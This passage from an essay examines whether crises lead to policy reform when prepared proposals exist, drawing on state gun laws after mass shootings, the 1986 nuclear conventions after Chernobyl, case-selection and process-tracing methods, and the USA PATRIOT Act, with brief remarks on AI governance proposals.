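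The effect of these shootings is easier to identify because state legislators don't control when they happen, whereas a finance minister may cause both a crisis and the reform that follows it. If shootings occur more or less at random across states, the states without one show what would otherwise have happened. Luca and colleagues compared each state before and after a shooting with all other states over the same years.

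They tested whether the timing of mass shootings was close to random. Of 32 economic, demographic and policy variables, only unemployment was associated with a higher chance of a shooting, and earlier gun bills and laws did not predict one. They also repeated the analysis 1,000 times with invented shootings at random dates, and found effects no more often than chance would produce. *Sticking to One's Guns* (Yousaf 2021) likewise concludes that mass shootings are largely random after accounting for population.

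A mass shooting increased the number of gun bills introduced in the state over the next year by about 15 per cent, or 2.4 bills in an average state. Each additional death raised the number by about 2.3 per cent. Attention seems to matter more than total harm, since mass shootings caused only 0.13 per cent of American gun deaths in the period. By a rough estimate, one death in a mass shooting led to as many new bills as about 125 ordinary gun murders. This part of the study supports Friedman, because a shock that barely changed the overall risk made legislators much more active.

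The kind of law that passed depended on which party was in power. Eight coders read summaries of the laws and judged whether each one tightened or loosened gun control, without knowing the purpose of the study or which state or party had produced the law. In states with Republican legislatures, the number of laws that loosened restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a shooting. Luca and colleagues found no significant change in Democratic legislatures, and no significant increase under either party in laws that tightened restrictions.

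The lack of a significant effect is weak evidence that Democratic legislatures did nothing. The margin of error for tightening laws in these states runs from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about a third. The analysis of direction uses only 37 per cent of the laws, mainly because the two coders assigned to each law often disagreed. Shootings that killed ten or more people did lead to more tightening laws under both parties, although this finding rests on only 11 observations. As with inflation, the response to an extreme crisis may differ from the usual response.

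Journalists have reached a different conclusion about Democrats. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) carried a Washington Post analysis in which the number of gun-control laws rose sharply in the year or two after high-profile shootings, mostly in Democratic-controlled states. *States More Active Than Congress in Enacting New Gun Controls*, from the American criminal justice association NCJA, gives a similar account and adds that Republican states tended to loosen their laws during lulls between such shootings.

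The two analyses measure different things. Luca and colleagues estimate the effect on the state where the shooting happened. If a famous massacre leads to new laws in every state at once, their method attributes the increase to the year rather than the shooting, as they acknowledge. The Post's analysis can pick up a national reaction, but it can't easily separate that reaction from other changes in those years. It also covers eight more years, through 2022.

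### The same shock, opposite measures

States can respond to mass shootings in opposite ways. California passed several new gun-control laws after a 2015 shooting in San Bernardino. In 2021, Texas stopped requiring a licence or training to carry a handgun, two years after a gunman attacked a Walmart in El Paso. Poliquin, one of the three researchers, gives both examples and stresses that California's tightening was not the usual pattern.

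These states had much the same ideas available to them, because laws are public and a legislator in Texas can quickly copy a Californian statute. If the choice of measure depended only on which ideas were available, similar shocks should have led to similar laws. Politicians instead chose among the available ideas according to what they and their supporters already wanted.

A defender could reply that the relevant ideas are those lying around among the people in power. On this view, Republican legislators had drafts for arming teachers ready and no use for drafts on background checks. This is probably true, but it makes party control the main explanation. It also changes the advice to advocates, since a crisis may help the other side's proposals when opponents hold the legislature.

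Republican legislatures also introduced 48 per cent more gun bills after a shooting, while the increase in Democratic legislatures was 11 per cent and not statistically significant. Luca and colleagues point out that supporters of gun rights were better organised during those years, and that gun-control groups had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association. Organisation may include having bills ready, but it also includes money, letters and votes, and the data can't separate these factors.

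Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that he expected gun-control campaigners, unlike their predecessors, to be "ready to promote specific policies" after future shootings. If such preparation matters, laws that tighten gun control should have become more common after shootings as these groups developed more proposals, especially in states where they did so early. Comparing those states with others governed by the same party would reduce the risk of mistaking a change in political support for an effect of preparation.

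### What the data leave out

*Do Crises Induce Reform?* (2017), a critical review with the same title as Drazen and Easterly's article, examines how researchers have measured crisis and reform. It observes that nobody yet fully understands how crises lead to reform. The measures researchers use are a large part of the difficulty.

Many studies identify a crisis partly by its consequences. In the data that Gokmen and colleagues used, a banking crisis can begin when the state takes over a failing bank or gives it large-scale help. A government that prevents a panic with an early reform may never appear in the list of crises, so the data can miss reforms that succeeded in calm periods. State ownership of banks also lowers the banking index, so a single rescue can both mark the start of a crisis and count as a retreat from reform. This overlap doesn't explain their main result, because the fall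 in the index followed the other types of crisis, not banking crises. But it would distort any study that looked at bank failures alone.

The length of the period studied also matters. Luca and colleagues count laws in the year after a shooting, so they would miss the Texas law of 2021. A longer period would catch slow reforms but would also include the effects of later crises. *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change* (Warnement 2015), a plan for a study of American hurricanes and earthquakes, argues for following a subject over decades. It cites Birkland's finding that debates after the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 and the loss of TWA flight 800 had left ideas for aviation security "on the shelf" by September 2001. On this account, a crisis that produces no law may still supply ideas for a later one, though a defender of the thesis could use this to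 explain away any crisis that produced no law.

These studies rarely record where a reform came from, which is their most serious gap as tests of Friedman's thesis. An index of trade policy rises by the same amount whether a minister cut tariffs using a plan from 1975 or one that officials wrote over a weekend. Luca and colleagues record when each bill was introduced and whether each law tightened or loosened gun restrictions, but not whether anyone had drafted the measure before the shooting. The comparisons can therefore test whether reform is more common after a crisis, but they leave largely untested the claim that preparation raises a proposal's chance of adoption.

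The IMF's role offers only a hint about whether ready-made proposals do better in a crisis. The Fund often arrives with a list of reforms and makes its loans conditional on them, an advantage few think tanks have. In democracies, a financial crisis raised the chance of IMF involvement by 12 percentage points, yet liberalisation did not increase on average. Gokmen and colleagues suspect that strikes, weak governments and divided voters offset the outside pressure. But they did not compare the measures on the IMF's lists with those that governments devised themselves, so ready-made proposals may have done better than the alternatives even without an overall increase in reform.

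The gun bills could provide a more direct test. Researchers could use text matching, as Wilkerson and colleagues did for Congress, to identify which bills introduced after a shooting repeated earlier bills from any state. They could then compare how often old and new measures became law in the year after a shooting and in quieter years when the same party was in power. If preparation helps in a crisis, the old measures should have an advantage after shootings that they lack at other times.

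## Matched cases and negative cases

Some outcomes are too rare to study statistically. For example, only three accidents at nuclear power plants have become famous worldwide, and only one of them quickly led to new treaties. Three cases are too few to estimate an average effect, but a researcher can read the documents for each one and find out which proposals existed beforehand, information that large datasets rarely include. How much the comparison can establish depends on which cases the researcher chooses.

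### Four kinds of case

Friedman's thesis involves a crisis and a prepared proposal, and either can occur without the other. Suppose a researcher follows many policy problems in several countries and records how often governments adopt a new measure on a problem within two years. The results, which are invented, might look like this:

| | Prepared proposal | No prepared proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **Crisis** | 30% | 20% |
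| **Calm** | 3% | 2% |

The researcher can't define the outcome as the adoption of a particular text, because the cases in the right-hand column have no prepared text. The definition has to describe what the measure does, such as "a binding duty to warn neighbouring countries", so that improvised measures count too.

Histories of successful reforms come almost entirely from the 30 per cent in the top left-hand cell. But governments also improvised a measure in 20 per cent of the crises for which nobody had a proposal ready, so preparation explains at most 10 of the 30 percentage points.

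Cases in which a proposal was ready but there was no crisis can contradict the claim that only a crisis produces change. These include the Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases and many reports that nobody acted on. Cases with neither a crisis nor a proposal provide a baseline for how often governments change policy.

Friedman's advice assumes that preparation helps more in a crisis than at other times. Comparing all four figures tests this assumption. In the table, preparation adds 10 percentage points in a crisis and only one in calm periods. If the calm figure for prepared proposals were 12 per cent instead of 3, preparation would add 10 points in both rows. Crises would still bring more change, but advocates would have no special reason to prepare for them.

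### Which failures count

At any moment, governments leave almost all possible policies unadopted, so a researcher can collect as many cases of non-adoption as they like, but most are worthless as evidence. For example, Austria, which has no coast, passed no law on offshore oil spills after the Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989.

In *The Possibility Principle*, Mahoney and Goertz (2004) advise researchers to choose only negative cases in which the outcome was possible. This keeps irrelevant cases from distorting the comparison. Suppose that two of 100 cases with neither a crisis nor a prepared proposal led to a new measure, a rate of 2 per cent. Adding 100 cases in which adoption was impossible would reduce the rate to 1 per cent and make the effects of both crises and preparation look larger than they are.

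A reasonable minimum for treating a policy proposal as a negative case is that somebody had the authority to adopt the measure, they could face the problem, and no equivalent measure was already in force. This test works less well when an outcome was possible but unlikely, because it sorts cases only into possible and impossible.

It also gives defenders of Friedman's thesis a new version of the closed-window excuse, since they could call every failed proposal impossible. The researcher therefore has to use documents written before anyone knew the result to judge what was possible.

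### Three ways to match cases

Seawright and Gerring's *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* (2008) describes seven ways of choosing cases: typical, diverse, extreme, deviant, influential, most similar and most different. The obvious choice for the preparation claim is most similar cases, which resemble each other in everything that might affect the outcome except preparation. In practice, the researcher has to decide which factors to hold constant.

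Researchers can compare the proposals available during a single crisis. The disaster, the ministers and the newspapers were the same for every proposal, so they can't explain why one succeeded and another failed. The proposals will still differ in cost, in who supported them and in whose interests they threatened. If a cheap old proposal beats an expensive new one, the reason may be its cost rather than its age.

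Following one proposal through several crises keeps its text roughly constant. This comparison can show which kinds of crisis help the proposal and how long its supporters had to wait, but not whether preparation helped, because the proposal was prepared every time. Supporters also revise the text between crises, so the version that passes may be easier to accept than the one that failed.

The closest test of the preparation claim compares governments that faced similar crises with different levels of preparation. For example, one river might flood two neighbouring provinces, only one of which has a drafted plan for moving houses off the flood plain. If that province adopts such a plan and the other does not, preparation is a plausible reason. But a government that drafted a plan probably also took floods more seriously and employed better engineers, so it might have acted even without the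 draft.

With a dozen or more cases, researchers can use qualitative comparative analysis, in which they code each case by the conditions present and look for combinations that regularly accompany the outcome. *Negative Case Selection* discusses combining this method with process tracing, where the choice of failures again affects what researchers can conclude.

### The nuclear texts before 1986

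Three nuclear accidents make a useful worked example because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published many of the relevant documents. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down but released little radioactivity. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread fallout across Europe. In March 2011 a tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. No treaty followed Three Mile Island. Five months after Chernobyl, governments signed two conventions, one on warning other countries of an accident and the other on helping the affected country. After Fukushima they agreed on a non-binding action plan.

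The idea of an assistance agreement was much older than Chernobyl. The IAEA's plan for arranging help after accidents dated from 1959, and Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden made a mutual assistance agreement in 1963. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1986), the agency's member states asked for more such agreements in 1964. Experts drafted model texts, which the agency sent to governments in June 1967. By 1986, the Nordic agreement was still the only one the agency had concluded with its members.

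The models had therefore been available for almost 12 years when the accident at Three Mile Island showed how they might be used. *International Response To Nuclear Power Reactor Safety Concerns* (1985), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the American government for Congress, describes how the number of technical staff at the site grew from 10 to almost 2,000 within two weeks, and how specialists from Italy, Japan, Spain, Switzerland and Taiwan joined the recovery work. Few countries could have found so many people alone. In a 1982 survey by the agency, 44 of 56 countries said that they might need outside help after a major radiation accident.

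In 1981 the United States began campaigning for a binding convention on assistance. American officials wanted to settle in advance who would command foreign teams, who would pay them and who would be liable if their advice made things worse. Some European governments doubted a convention was necessary. Fifty-four experts met in June 1982 and accepted the substance of the American position, but recommended putting it in a non-binding circular because a convention could take a long time.

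The circular became the IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984). Experts from the United States and the Soviet Union helped prepare a companion document on warning other countries, the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985).

By then the American government had given up on a treaty for the time being. In May 1985, less than a year before the reactor at Chernobyl exploded, the State Department told the GAO that other countries were not prepared to negotiate one, mainly because many feared interference in domestic matters such as nuclear safety regulation. The department saw "no prospect of an imminent change in this situation".

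This letter shows a risk in applying the possibility principle. The State Department knew the subject and had just spent several years negotiating, yet a researcher who relied on its judgement would have ruled out a treaty in 1986 as impossible. Expert opinion from the time is better than hindsight, but a pessimistic letter should not be enough to exclude a case.

### How much of the two conventions was old

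On 21 May 1986 the IAEA's governing board asked for two agreements and, according to the *IAEA Bulletin*, told the drafters to take both sets of guidelines into account. Experts from 62 countries met on 21 July and finished on 15 August. Their texts, published in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), closely resemble the guidelines, which explains why the experts needed less than four weeks.

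The 1984 guidelines gave the country requesting help overall control of the operation on its territory. The country sending help was to name someone to take charge of its people and equipment, in cooperation with the local authorities. Article 3 of the draft assistance convention divides command the same way, in much the same words. The main difference is that "should" became "shall" in the sentence on overall control.

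The test for when to warn other countries also predates the draft notification convention. Under the 1985 guidelines, an accident was reportable if radioactive material had crossed or might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance", a phrase the draft repeats. The guidelines also listed seven kinds of information to provide in an emergency, including the weather, the characteristics of the release and the protective measures taken, and the draft covers all seven.

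The guidelines on warnings only advised neighbouring countries that they "may wish to consider" making arrangements with each other. The notification convention obliges every country that joins it to warn any other country that an accident may affect, and to tell the agency. The assistance convention counts as a prepared proposal, because the United States had sought a binding treaty since 1981. The notification convention is harder to classify, because most of its technical content already existed, but the worldwide legal duty that made it important was not in the guidelines.

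The evidence for the prior-existence claim is better here than in most case histories because the wording matches and the board told the drafters which documents to use. The negotiating record that the IAEA later published includes both sets of guidelines alongside the working drafts.

### What governments left out

The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that neither agreement faced serious opposition. One reason is that governments had left out the provisions likely to cause it. Several countries wanted to require governments to disclose accidents involving nuclear weapons, and some wanted them to report smaller accidents too. The conference adopted neither proposal, according to another Los Angeles Times report. The Netherlands then asked countries to report voluntarily any accident that required an emergency response outside the plant.

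The broader duty to warn, including about military accidents, also had a partial precedent. France, which had nuclear weapons, had signed agreements with Switzerland in 1979 and West Germany in 1981 that covered any event that might spread radiation across the border, though the IAEA Bulletin notes that they made an exception for military secrets. Governments still chose the narrower rule. Under Article 3 of the draft convention, countries "may" report other nuclear accidents but don't have to.

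They also left reactor safety to each country. The agency had published voluntary safety codes for nuclear plants since the late 1970s, so making them binding would not have required writing technical rules from scratch. The codes remained voluntary after all three accidents. But they count as a passed-over proposal for binding standards only if someone had proposed making them binding before the accident.

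Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, eight years after Chernobyl, but its obligations are general and it relies on countries to review one another's reports. After Fukushima, Yukiya Amano, director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency, suggested that the agency's experts check one reactor in ten over three years. The action plan governments approved in September 2011 kept such reviews voluntary. Switzerland later proposed amending the convention so that safety goals for new reactors would also apply to existing ones, but in 2015 governments adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

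These outcomes suggest that a proposal's subject mattered at least as much as its age. Old texts on warnings and assistance became law, perhaps because they required little of governments unless there was an accident. Countries could also opt out of the notification convention's procedures for settling disputes. Proposals on military secrecy or domestic safety rules failed whether they were old or new. But the number of proposals is small, and nobody has compiled a full list. A researcher could start with the experts' report, which has proposals on the notification convention's scope attached. A note released by the UK government also refers to lists of proposals for work after Chernobyl, from an expert report, an expanded safety programme and the resolutions of the agency's General Conference.

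### What the comparison rules out

The three accidents can at least eliminate some simple explanations for why only Chernobyl led to new treaties.

| Condition | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| The IAEA existed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model text on assistance existed | Yes | Yes | Treaty already in force |
| Highest rating on the international accident scale | No | Yes | Yes |
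| Serious contamination abroad | No | Yes | No |
| Government hid the accident from neighbours | No | Yes | No |
| New binding treaty within two years | No | Yes | No |

The agency's existence can't explain the difference by itself, because the agency existed each time. Severity alone can't explain it either, since Chernobyl and Fukushima have the same rating. Three Mile Island shows that a model text was not enough. Any of these three factors may still have been necessary in 1986. The agency provided experts and a place where both sides in the Cold War already met, and governments probably could not have finished so quickly without it.

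The 2011 Fukushima accident is a poor negative case for some purposes. Governments could not respond to it by creating treaties on warnings and assistance, because they had already done so in 1986. Under the possibility principle, it counts as a negative case only for measures that did not yet exist, such as binding safety standards. A researcher who simply recorded "no treaty" would mistake the successful reform of 1986 for evidence that crises no longer led to reform by 2011.

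The comparison still can't separate several explanations, because they vary together. Chernobyl harmed other countries, and the Soviet government took 68 hours to disclose it. The guidelines of 1984 and 1985 were newer and more detailed than the models available in 1979. Mikhail Gorbachev, who was more interested than his predecessors in cooperating with the West, had also come to power. Any or all of these could have made the difference. Four conditions that can each be present or absent have 16 possible combinations, and three accidents can cover at most three of them.

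In January 1978, Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a small nuclear reactor, fell to earth and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. The Soviet Union had not warned Canada beforehand. No new treaty followed, and the United Nations adopted only non-binding principles on such satellites, in 1992. This suggests that cross-border contamination is not enough by itself to produce a treaty. But the match with Chernobyl is loose, because the debris fell on an almost empty region, while Chernobyl's fallout reached farms and cities in many countries.

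The two conventions also need separate explanations. The Los Angeles Times traced the notification agreement to the Soviet delay, and after three days of silence a duty to warn was an obvious demand. Governments might well have agreed to one without any guidelines, although drafting it would probably have taken longer. The assistance convention was a less obvious response to an accident whose main lesson abroad was about secrecy. The proposal was already years old, and governments took it up together with the more urgent agreement. If preparation changed what governments did in 1986, as well as how fast they did it, the assistance convention is the most likely example.

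### A review of warning shots

Writers on AI governance often discuss "warning shots", events that alert people to a much greater danger without themselves being a global catastrophe. An online review for this audience compares Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the discovery of the ozone hole and Covid-19, and tries to explain when such events lead to international agreements. It also covers the earlier SARS and Ebola outbreaks. Because several of these events produced no new treaty, the review is more informative than one that covers only successes.

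The author finds five conditions that favour an agreement: a capable existing institution, a clear cause, harm in several countries, governments whose interests align, and an available solution. But the author draws both the conditions and the evidence for them from the same cases. Anyone who has read about a few successes and a few failures can find five features that distinguish them. A test would define the conditions first, then apply them to crises that were not used to choose them. The review suggests several candidates for later study, including acid rain and the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia.

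"Aligned governments" also comes close to describing the outcome. If countries have just signed a treaty, a historian will nearly always conclude that their interests had aligned. A researcher would have to measure alignment before the negotiations to use this condition fairly. The State Department's 1985 letter shows how much such a measurement could differ from what happened next.

The review does not count passed-over proposals, which affects its account of both nuclear accidents. It treats Three Mile Island as a domestic failure that exposed no gap in international law, but the model assistance agreements were already 12 years old, and two years later the United States was campaigning for a treaty to fill such a gap. For Chernobyl, the review credits the agency's ability to draft treaties quickly but omits the guidelines that the drafters used. These omissions make preparation look irrelevant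 in 1979, when it failed, and less specific than it was in 1986, when it succeeded.

The review's conditions overlap and depend on political circumstances, and it offers them only as a rough guide, not as a model for making predictions. The cases were also chosen for practical reasons. They are well documented, easy to separate from other events and already familiar in discussions of AI.

### Chatham House's three crises

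In their Chatham House paper on how a crisis could lead to global AI governance, Wilkinson and colleagues study the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and Covid-19. WannaCry was malicious software that locked more than 200,000 computers within a day and disrupted British hospitals. The researchers chose the three crises for their differences, including in the kind of response, which was interventionist in one case, networked in another and improvised in the third.

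The banking collapse, the computer worm and the pandemic are diverse cases in Seawright and Gerring's terms. Such cases are good for finding out what can happen but not why, because almost everything differs between them. Each was also chosen partly for the type of response it produced, so together they can't show how often crises lead to coordination.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the response to the financial crisis succeeded because the harm was symmetric, the causes were clear, the institutions already existed and authority was concentrated. The World Health Organization also existed before Covid-19, but they say it was weak and could not enforce its rules. That may be right, but the G20, which they count among the useful institutions in the financial crisis, cannot enforce its decisions on members either. Unless researchers define "strong" in advance, they can easily find a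 strong institution wherever coordination succeeded.

The paper does not list the proposals that were available before each crisis, so its cases can't show whether prepared proposals did better than improvised ones. It does mention one ready solution that many organisations ignored. About two months before the WannaCry attack, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that WannaCry exploited, but many organisations, including parts of the British health service, had not installed it. The patch was software, not policy, but it shows that a finished solution can go unused even when it is free and widely available.

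The paper's account of Chernobyl, in which Cold War tensions had blocked the binding conventions before 1986, also needs correcting. The GAO report gives other reasons why no assistance treaty was agreed, including fear of interference in domestic regulation, worries about liability and the time needed to negotiate. Some of the doubts came from Western Europe. Cold War suspicion mattered more in a dispute over sharing reports of reactor incidents, where American officials feared that the Soviet Union would take information without giving much in return.

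Wilkinson and colleagues say that their chapter is "not a comprehensive crisis audit" and that they do not claim crises are desirable. They also warn that crises have not reliably produced good governance. They use the cases to find lessons and cautionary tales, which is reasonable.

Above all, they recommend that governments draft off-the-shelf treaty frameworks for AI now. Each framework would have a fixed core of obligations, parts that negotiators could adapt to the crisis, and a ready-to-use means of enforcement. Questions that countries can't yet agree on, such as how to share the costs, could wait.

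None of the paper's three case studies provides a clear example of such a treaty. The nuclear guidelines come closer and support the recommendation better. They were modular enough for two neighbouring countries to use, experts from rival countries had already agreed on them, and they became the basis of international law within months of the Chernobyl disaster. But the crisis did not make the questions that governments had postponed easy to settle. The hardest of these had been binding safety standards, which governments still left out after Chernobyl. An AI framework that postpones limits on the most powerful systems might pass just as quickly after a crisis, but still without those limits.

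## Counterfactual analysis and process tracing within one case

Governments already had the 1984 guidelines when they agreed on the 1986 nuclear assistance convention. Comparing Chernobyl with other accidents can't establish whether they would have accepted the same duties without those guidelines. To find out, a researcher has to study that case alone and work out what would have happened in the summer of 1986 without them.

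The question about any prepared proposal is whether the government would have adopted the same measure, at the same time and in the same form, if the draft had not existed. The draft may have determined whether the government adopted any measure at all, or it may only have brought the measure forward by a few months. Or the government may have been certain to act that month, and the draft affected only what it did.

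Some of these effects matter more to an advocate than others. Suppose that a minister is sure to ban building on flood plains after a flood. A draft that defines a flood plain by the worst flood in a hundred years, instead of the worst in twenty, may determine whether thousands of houses can be built, even though it did nothing to bring about the ban. Saving three months may matter very little, unless the policy window would have closed in that time, in which case speed also affects whether the measure passes.

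### Rules for removing a draft from history

Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argues that a researcher explaining a single event must either find real cases in which the supposed cause was absent or imagine one in a counterfactual. The researcher supports an imagined case with facts about the period and general principles about how people behave.

*Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, edited by Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin (1996), sets out six criteria for judging counterfactual arguments. In *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, Virmajoki (2020) reviews all six and disputes several. Together with Fearon's article, these two works give four rules that are useful for studying drafts.

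To test the preparation claim, a researcher should imagine the case without the draft but with the same campaigners and expert officials. The result depends on why the draft is missing. Virmajoki's example is a breakfast of oatmeal. If there had been no oatmeal because nobody had gone shopping, there would probably have been no bread either, but if the children had eaten it all, he could have had bread. Similarly, a draft might be missing because its author fell ill, or because nobody thought the problem worth writing about. In the second case, the campaigners and expert officials would be missing too, and the researcher would credit the draft with everything they did.

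A counterfactual should leave the rest of history as it was. One in which Napoleon has missiles is hard to assess because no real case resembles it. Fearon states the requirement more exactly with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term "cotenability", which means that the imagined change must be compatible with the facts the argument relies on. Stephen Van Evera, for example, argued that a general war in 1914 would have been much less likely if Europe's leaders had not believed so strongly in attacking first. Scott Sagan replied that states with purely defensive armies could not have made credible threats on behalf of their allies, which might have led to war in another way. If Sagan is right, removing the belief would also have changed other things in 1914.

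Fearon expects small causes, such as specific policy decisions, to meet this requirement more often than large ones like nationalism. This helps researchers who study proposals, because a ten-page draft is much easier to remove in a counterfactual than a belief shared by several general staffs.

A counterfactual argument should state its **connecting principles**, the general claims that lead from the missing draft to the missing law. A historian might argue that a ministry needs three months to write a bill of this length, and that the window closed after two. Stating these claims lets a critic dispute either one instead of only the conclusion.

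**The historian can test the principle's other implications.** If the ministry really needs three months, its other bills of that length should have taken about as long. If it once wrote one in four days, the principle is wrong and the counterfactual loses its support. Virmajoki warns that such tests are seldom conclusive, because each prediction also relies on background assumptions that may be wrong. For example, the ministry may have borrowed most of the four-day bill from abroad, which the historian can also check.

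A common objection is that the draft was bound to exist, since any competent ministry would have produced one. Fearon answers that whether a cause had to occur has no direct bearing on whether it had an effect. The logic is correct, but it doesn't justify the advice to advocates. If someone else would have written much the same text, the law may have depended on having some draft but not this particular one, and the advocate could have spent the time on something else.

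### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Process tracing is the search for traces that each rival explanation should have left. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sets out four tests for it, building on work by Van Evera and Andrew Bennett. The tests differ in what passing or failing them shows about an explanation.

A *hoop test* is a test that a hypothesis must pass to remain viable. If a draft shaped a law, somebody who worked on the law must have known the draft's contents before the law took shape. If nobody did, the hypothesis is false. Passing the test provides little support for the hypothesis, because officials have access to thousands of documents they never use.

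A *smoking-gun test*, by contrast, is a search for evidence that would nearly confirm the hypothesis, such as a dated note from the minister's office admitting that the staff had nothing to propose until they read the draft. Not finding the note would weaken the hypothesis only a little, because few officials write such notes.

A *straw-in-the-wind* test shifts the balance slightly whatever the result. A *doubly decisive* test, which is rare, confirms one explanation and eliminates its rivals. Collier adds that these categories are rough, and that the same evidence may fall into different categories depending on what the researcher already knows.

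Many success stories about prepared proposals treat a hoop test as a smoking gun. An advocate shows that the draft predated the law and that its author had met the minister. Both facts must be true if the draft mattered, but they would often be true even if it had no effect on the law.

### Adding up the evidence

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, would drop the four categories, because evidence can have any degree of strength. They prefer to compare two hypotheses with Bayes' rule in its odds form:

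odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | first hypothesis) / P(evidence | second hypothesis)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. To estimate it, the researcher assumes the first hypothesis is true and asks how surprising the evidence would be, then does the same for the second.

When a law's text resembles an older draft, a researcher can compare two hypotheses. One is that the draft mattered, meaning that without it the government would not have adopted the same measure at the same time and in the same form. The other is that the government would have done so anyway. A researcher with no reason to favour either starts with odds of 1 to 1. Suppose that matching text is twice as likely if the draft mattered, and that an internal memo citing the draft is five times as likely. If the two clues are independent, finding both raises the odds that the draft mattered to 1 × 2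 × 5, or 10 to 1, a probability of 10/11 (about 91 per cent).

But the clues may well be connected, because an official who copies from a draft has a reason to cite it. Under Bayes' rule, the researcher must therefore estimate the likelihood ratio for the memo by treating the matching text as already known.

| How the clues are connected | Odds that the draft mattered | Probability |
|---|---|---|
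| Under each hypothesis, the match makes a memo neither more nor less likely | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| Only officials who copied the text write such memos | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| Officials cite the draft whenever they copy it, and never otherwise | 2 to 1 | 67% |

In the second row, the memo already implies the match, so counting both would count the same fact twice. In the third row, the two clues always occur together, so the memo can be no stronger evidence than the match, and the original estimate of five was a mistake.

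The starting odds also affect the result. A sceptic who began with odds of 1 to 4 in favour of the draft would finish at 10 to 4, a probability of 71 per cent, even if the clues were independent. Fairfield and Charman recommend trying several starting points, or reporting only the likelihood ratios so that readers can supply their own. In their worked example, on Chile's 2005 tax reform, they use six pieces of evidence to compare one explanation with three rivals, then vary the starting odds and the ratios to see how much the conclusion changes.

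Fairfield and Charman also measure the strength of evidence in decibels, as 10 times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. In this example, the matching text provides 3 decibels and the memo provides 7. They suggest about 30 decibels, or 1,000 to 1, for decisive evidence, and they object to an earlier illustration of a smoking gun in which the ratio was only 4 to 1, or 6 decibels. By that standard, even a memo that names the draft is well short of a smoking gun.

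Another difficulty is that "the draft did not matter" can mean several things. Fairfield and Charman illustrate the problem with a murder. If suspect A's glove is at the scene, how strongly it counts against A depends on who the other suspect is. A stranger is unlikely to have left A's glove there, but a bitter former spouse might have planted it. For a law, one alternative is that officials invented the measure separately. Another is that they had already decided on it and copied the draft to save work. Matching text is strong evidence against separate invention but no evidence against copying for convenience, since the text would match in that case too. To rule out copying for convenience, a researcher needs other evidence, such as minutes showing that ministers were still undecided on the day the draft arrived.

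All these ratios are guesses, and Fairfield and Charman admit that putting numbers on qualitative evidence is partly arbitrary. Other scholars have questioned whether the method is worth the effort, and *Understanding Bayesianism* (Charman, Fairfield and Bennett 2021) defends it. The method's main benefit here is that it helps two people who disagree about a draft find which clue they disagree about.

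### The USA PATRIOT Act

The USA PATRIOT Act, one of gabsherm's three examples of prepared crisis legislation, is a good case for these methods. President George W. Bush signed it on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September. Among many other things, it widened the government's powers to monitor communications. Researchers can separate the old surveillance measures from the new ones using bills in Congress and the Justice Department's draft, which the House Judiciary Committee published with its hearing of 24 September.

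#### Proposed and refused before the attacks

Some of the PATRIOT Act's measures had failed in Congress before. In February 2000, Senators Charles Schumer and Jon Kyl introduced S. 2092, which would have extended the rules on pen registers to computer networks and let one court order apply across the country. A pen register records the numbers a telephone dials but not the conversation. The Clinton administration proposed similar changes that summer. Congress enacted neither proposal, but section 216 of the PATRIOT Act makes both changes.

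Section 213 allows investigators to search a property and tell the owner later. Bills against methamphetamine in 1999 and 2000 contained a similar rule until Congress took it out.

Roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from one telephone to another, are harder to classify. The Clinton administration asked for easier use of them in criminal cases after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995. Congress left this change out of its 1996 antiterrorism law but accepted it in October 1998, in an intelligence spending law, two months after the bombings of the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. The PATRIOT Act then extended roving wiretaps to intelligence investigations. This was a new measure if applying the technique to a different kind of investigation is enough to count as new, but on a looser standard the measure was at least six years old.

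#### New that autumn

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 allowed a special court to approve wiretaps if gathering foreign intelligence was "the purpose". Courts and officials had generally taken this to mean the main purpose, so the Justice Department limited how closely prosecutors could work with intelligence investigators. The department's September draft asked Congress to change the words to "a purpose", and Congress settled on "a significant purpose". Officials had complained about the limits for years, but the proposal to remove them by rewording this test seems to date from that September.

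Congress also set many of the new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005 unless lawmakers renewed them, a limit the department had not requested.

#### Refused even then

The department wanted prosecutors to be able to use recordings from foreign governments' wiretaps, even if the wiretaps would have been unconstitutional had American officials carried them out. Congress dropped this proposal. The department also wanted to demand business records in intelligence cases without a court order. Since 1998 the FBI had been able to get court orders for records from a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car-rental companies. Congress extended that power to "any tangible things" but kept the court-order requirement.

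#### What would have happened otherwise

Fearon points out that claiming one cause mattered more than another requires at least two counterfactuals. For the PATRIOT Act, one counterfactual removes the attacks and keeps the drafts, and the other does the reverse.

The year 2000 comes close to the first. The internet-tracing bills existed and the Justice Department supported the change, but Congress did not pass it. Lawmakers might have accepted it within a few years, since they had accepted roving wiretaps in 1998. Courts were already approving such orders under the old telephone law, according to guidance the department sent its prosecutors after the Act passed. But it is hard to construct a plausible history in which Congress adopted all these measures in October 2001 without the attacks, which supports the crisis claim for this group of measures.

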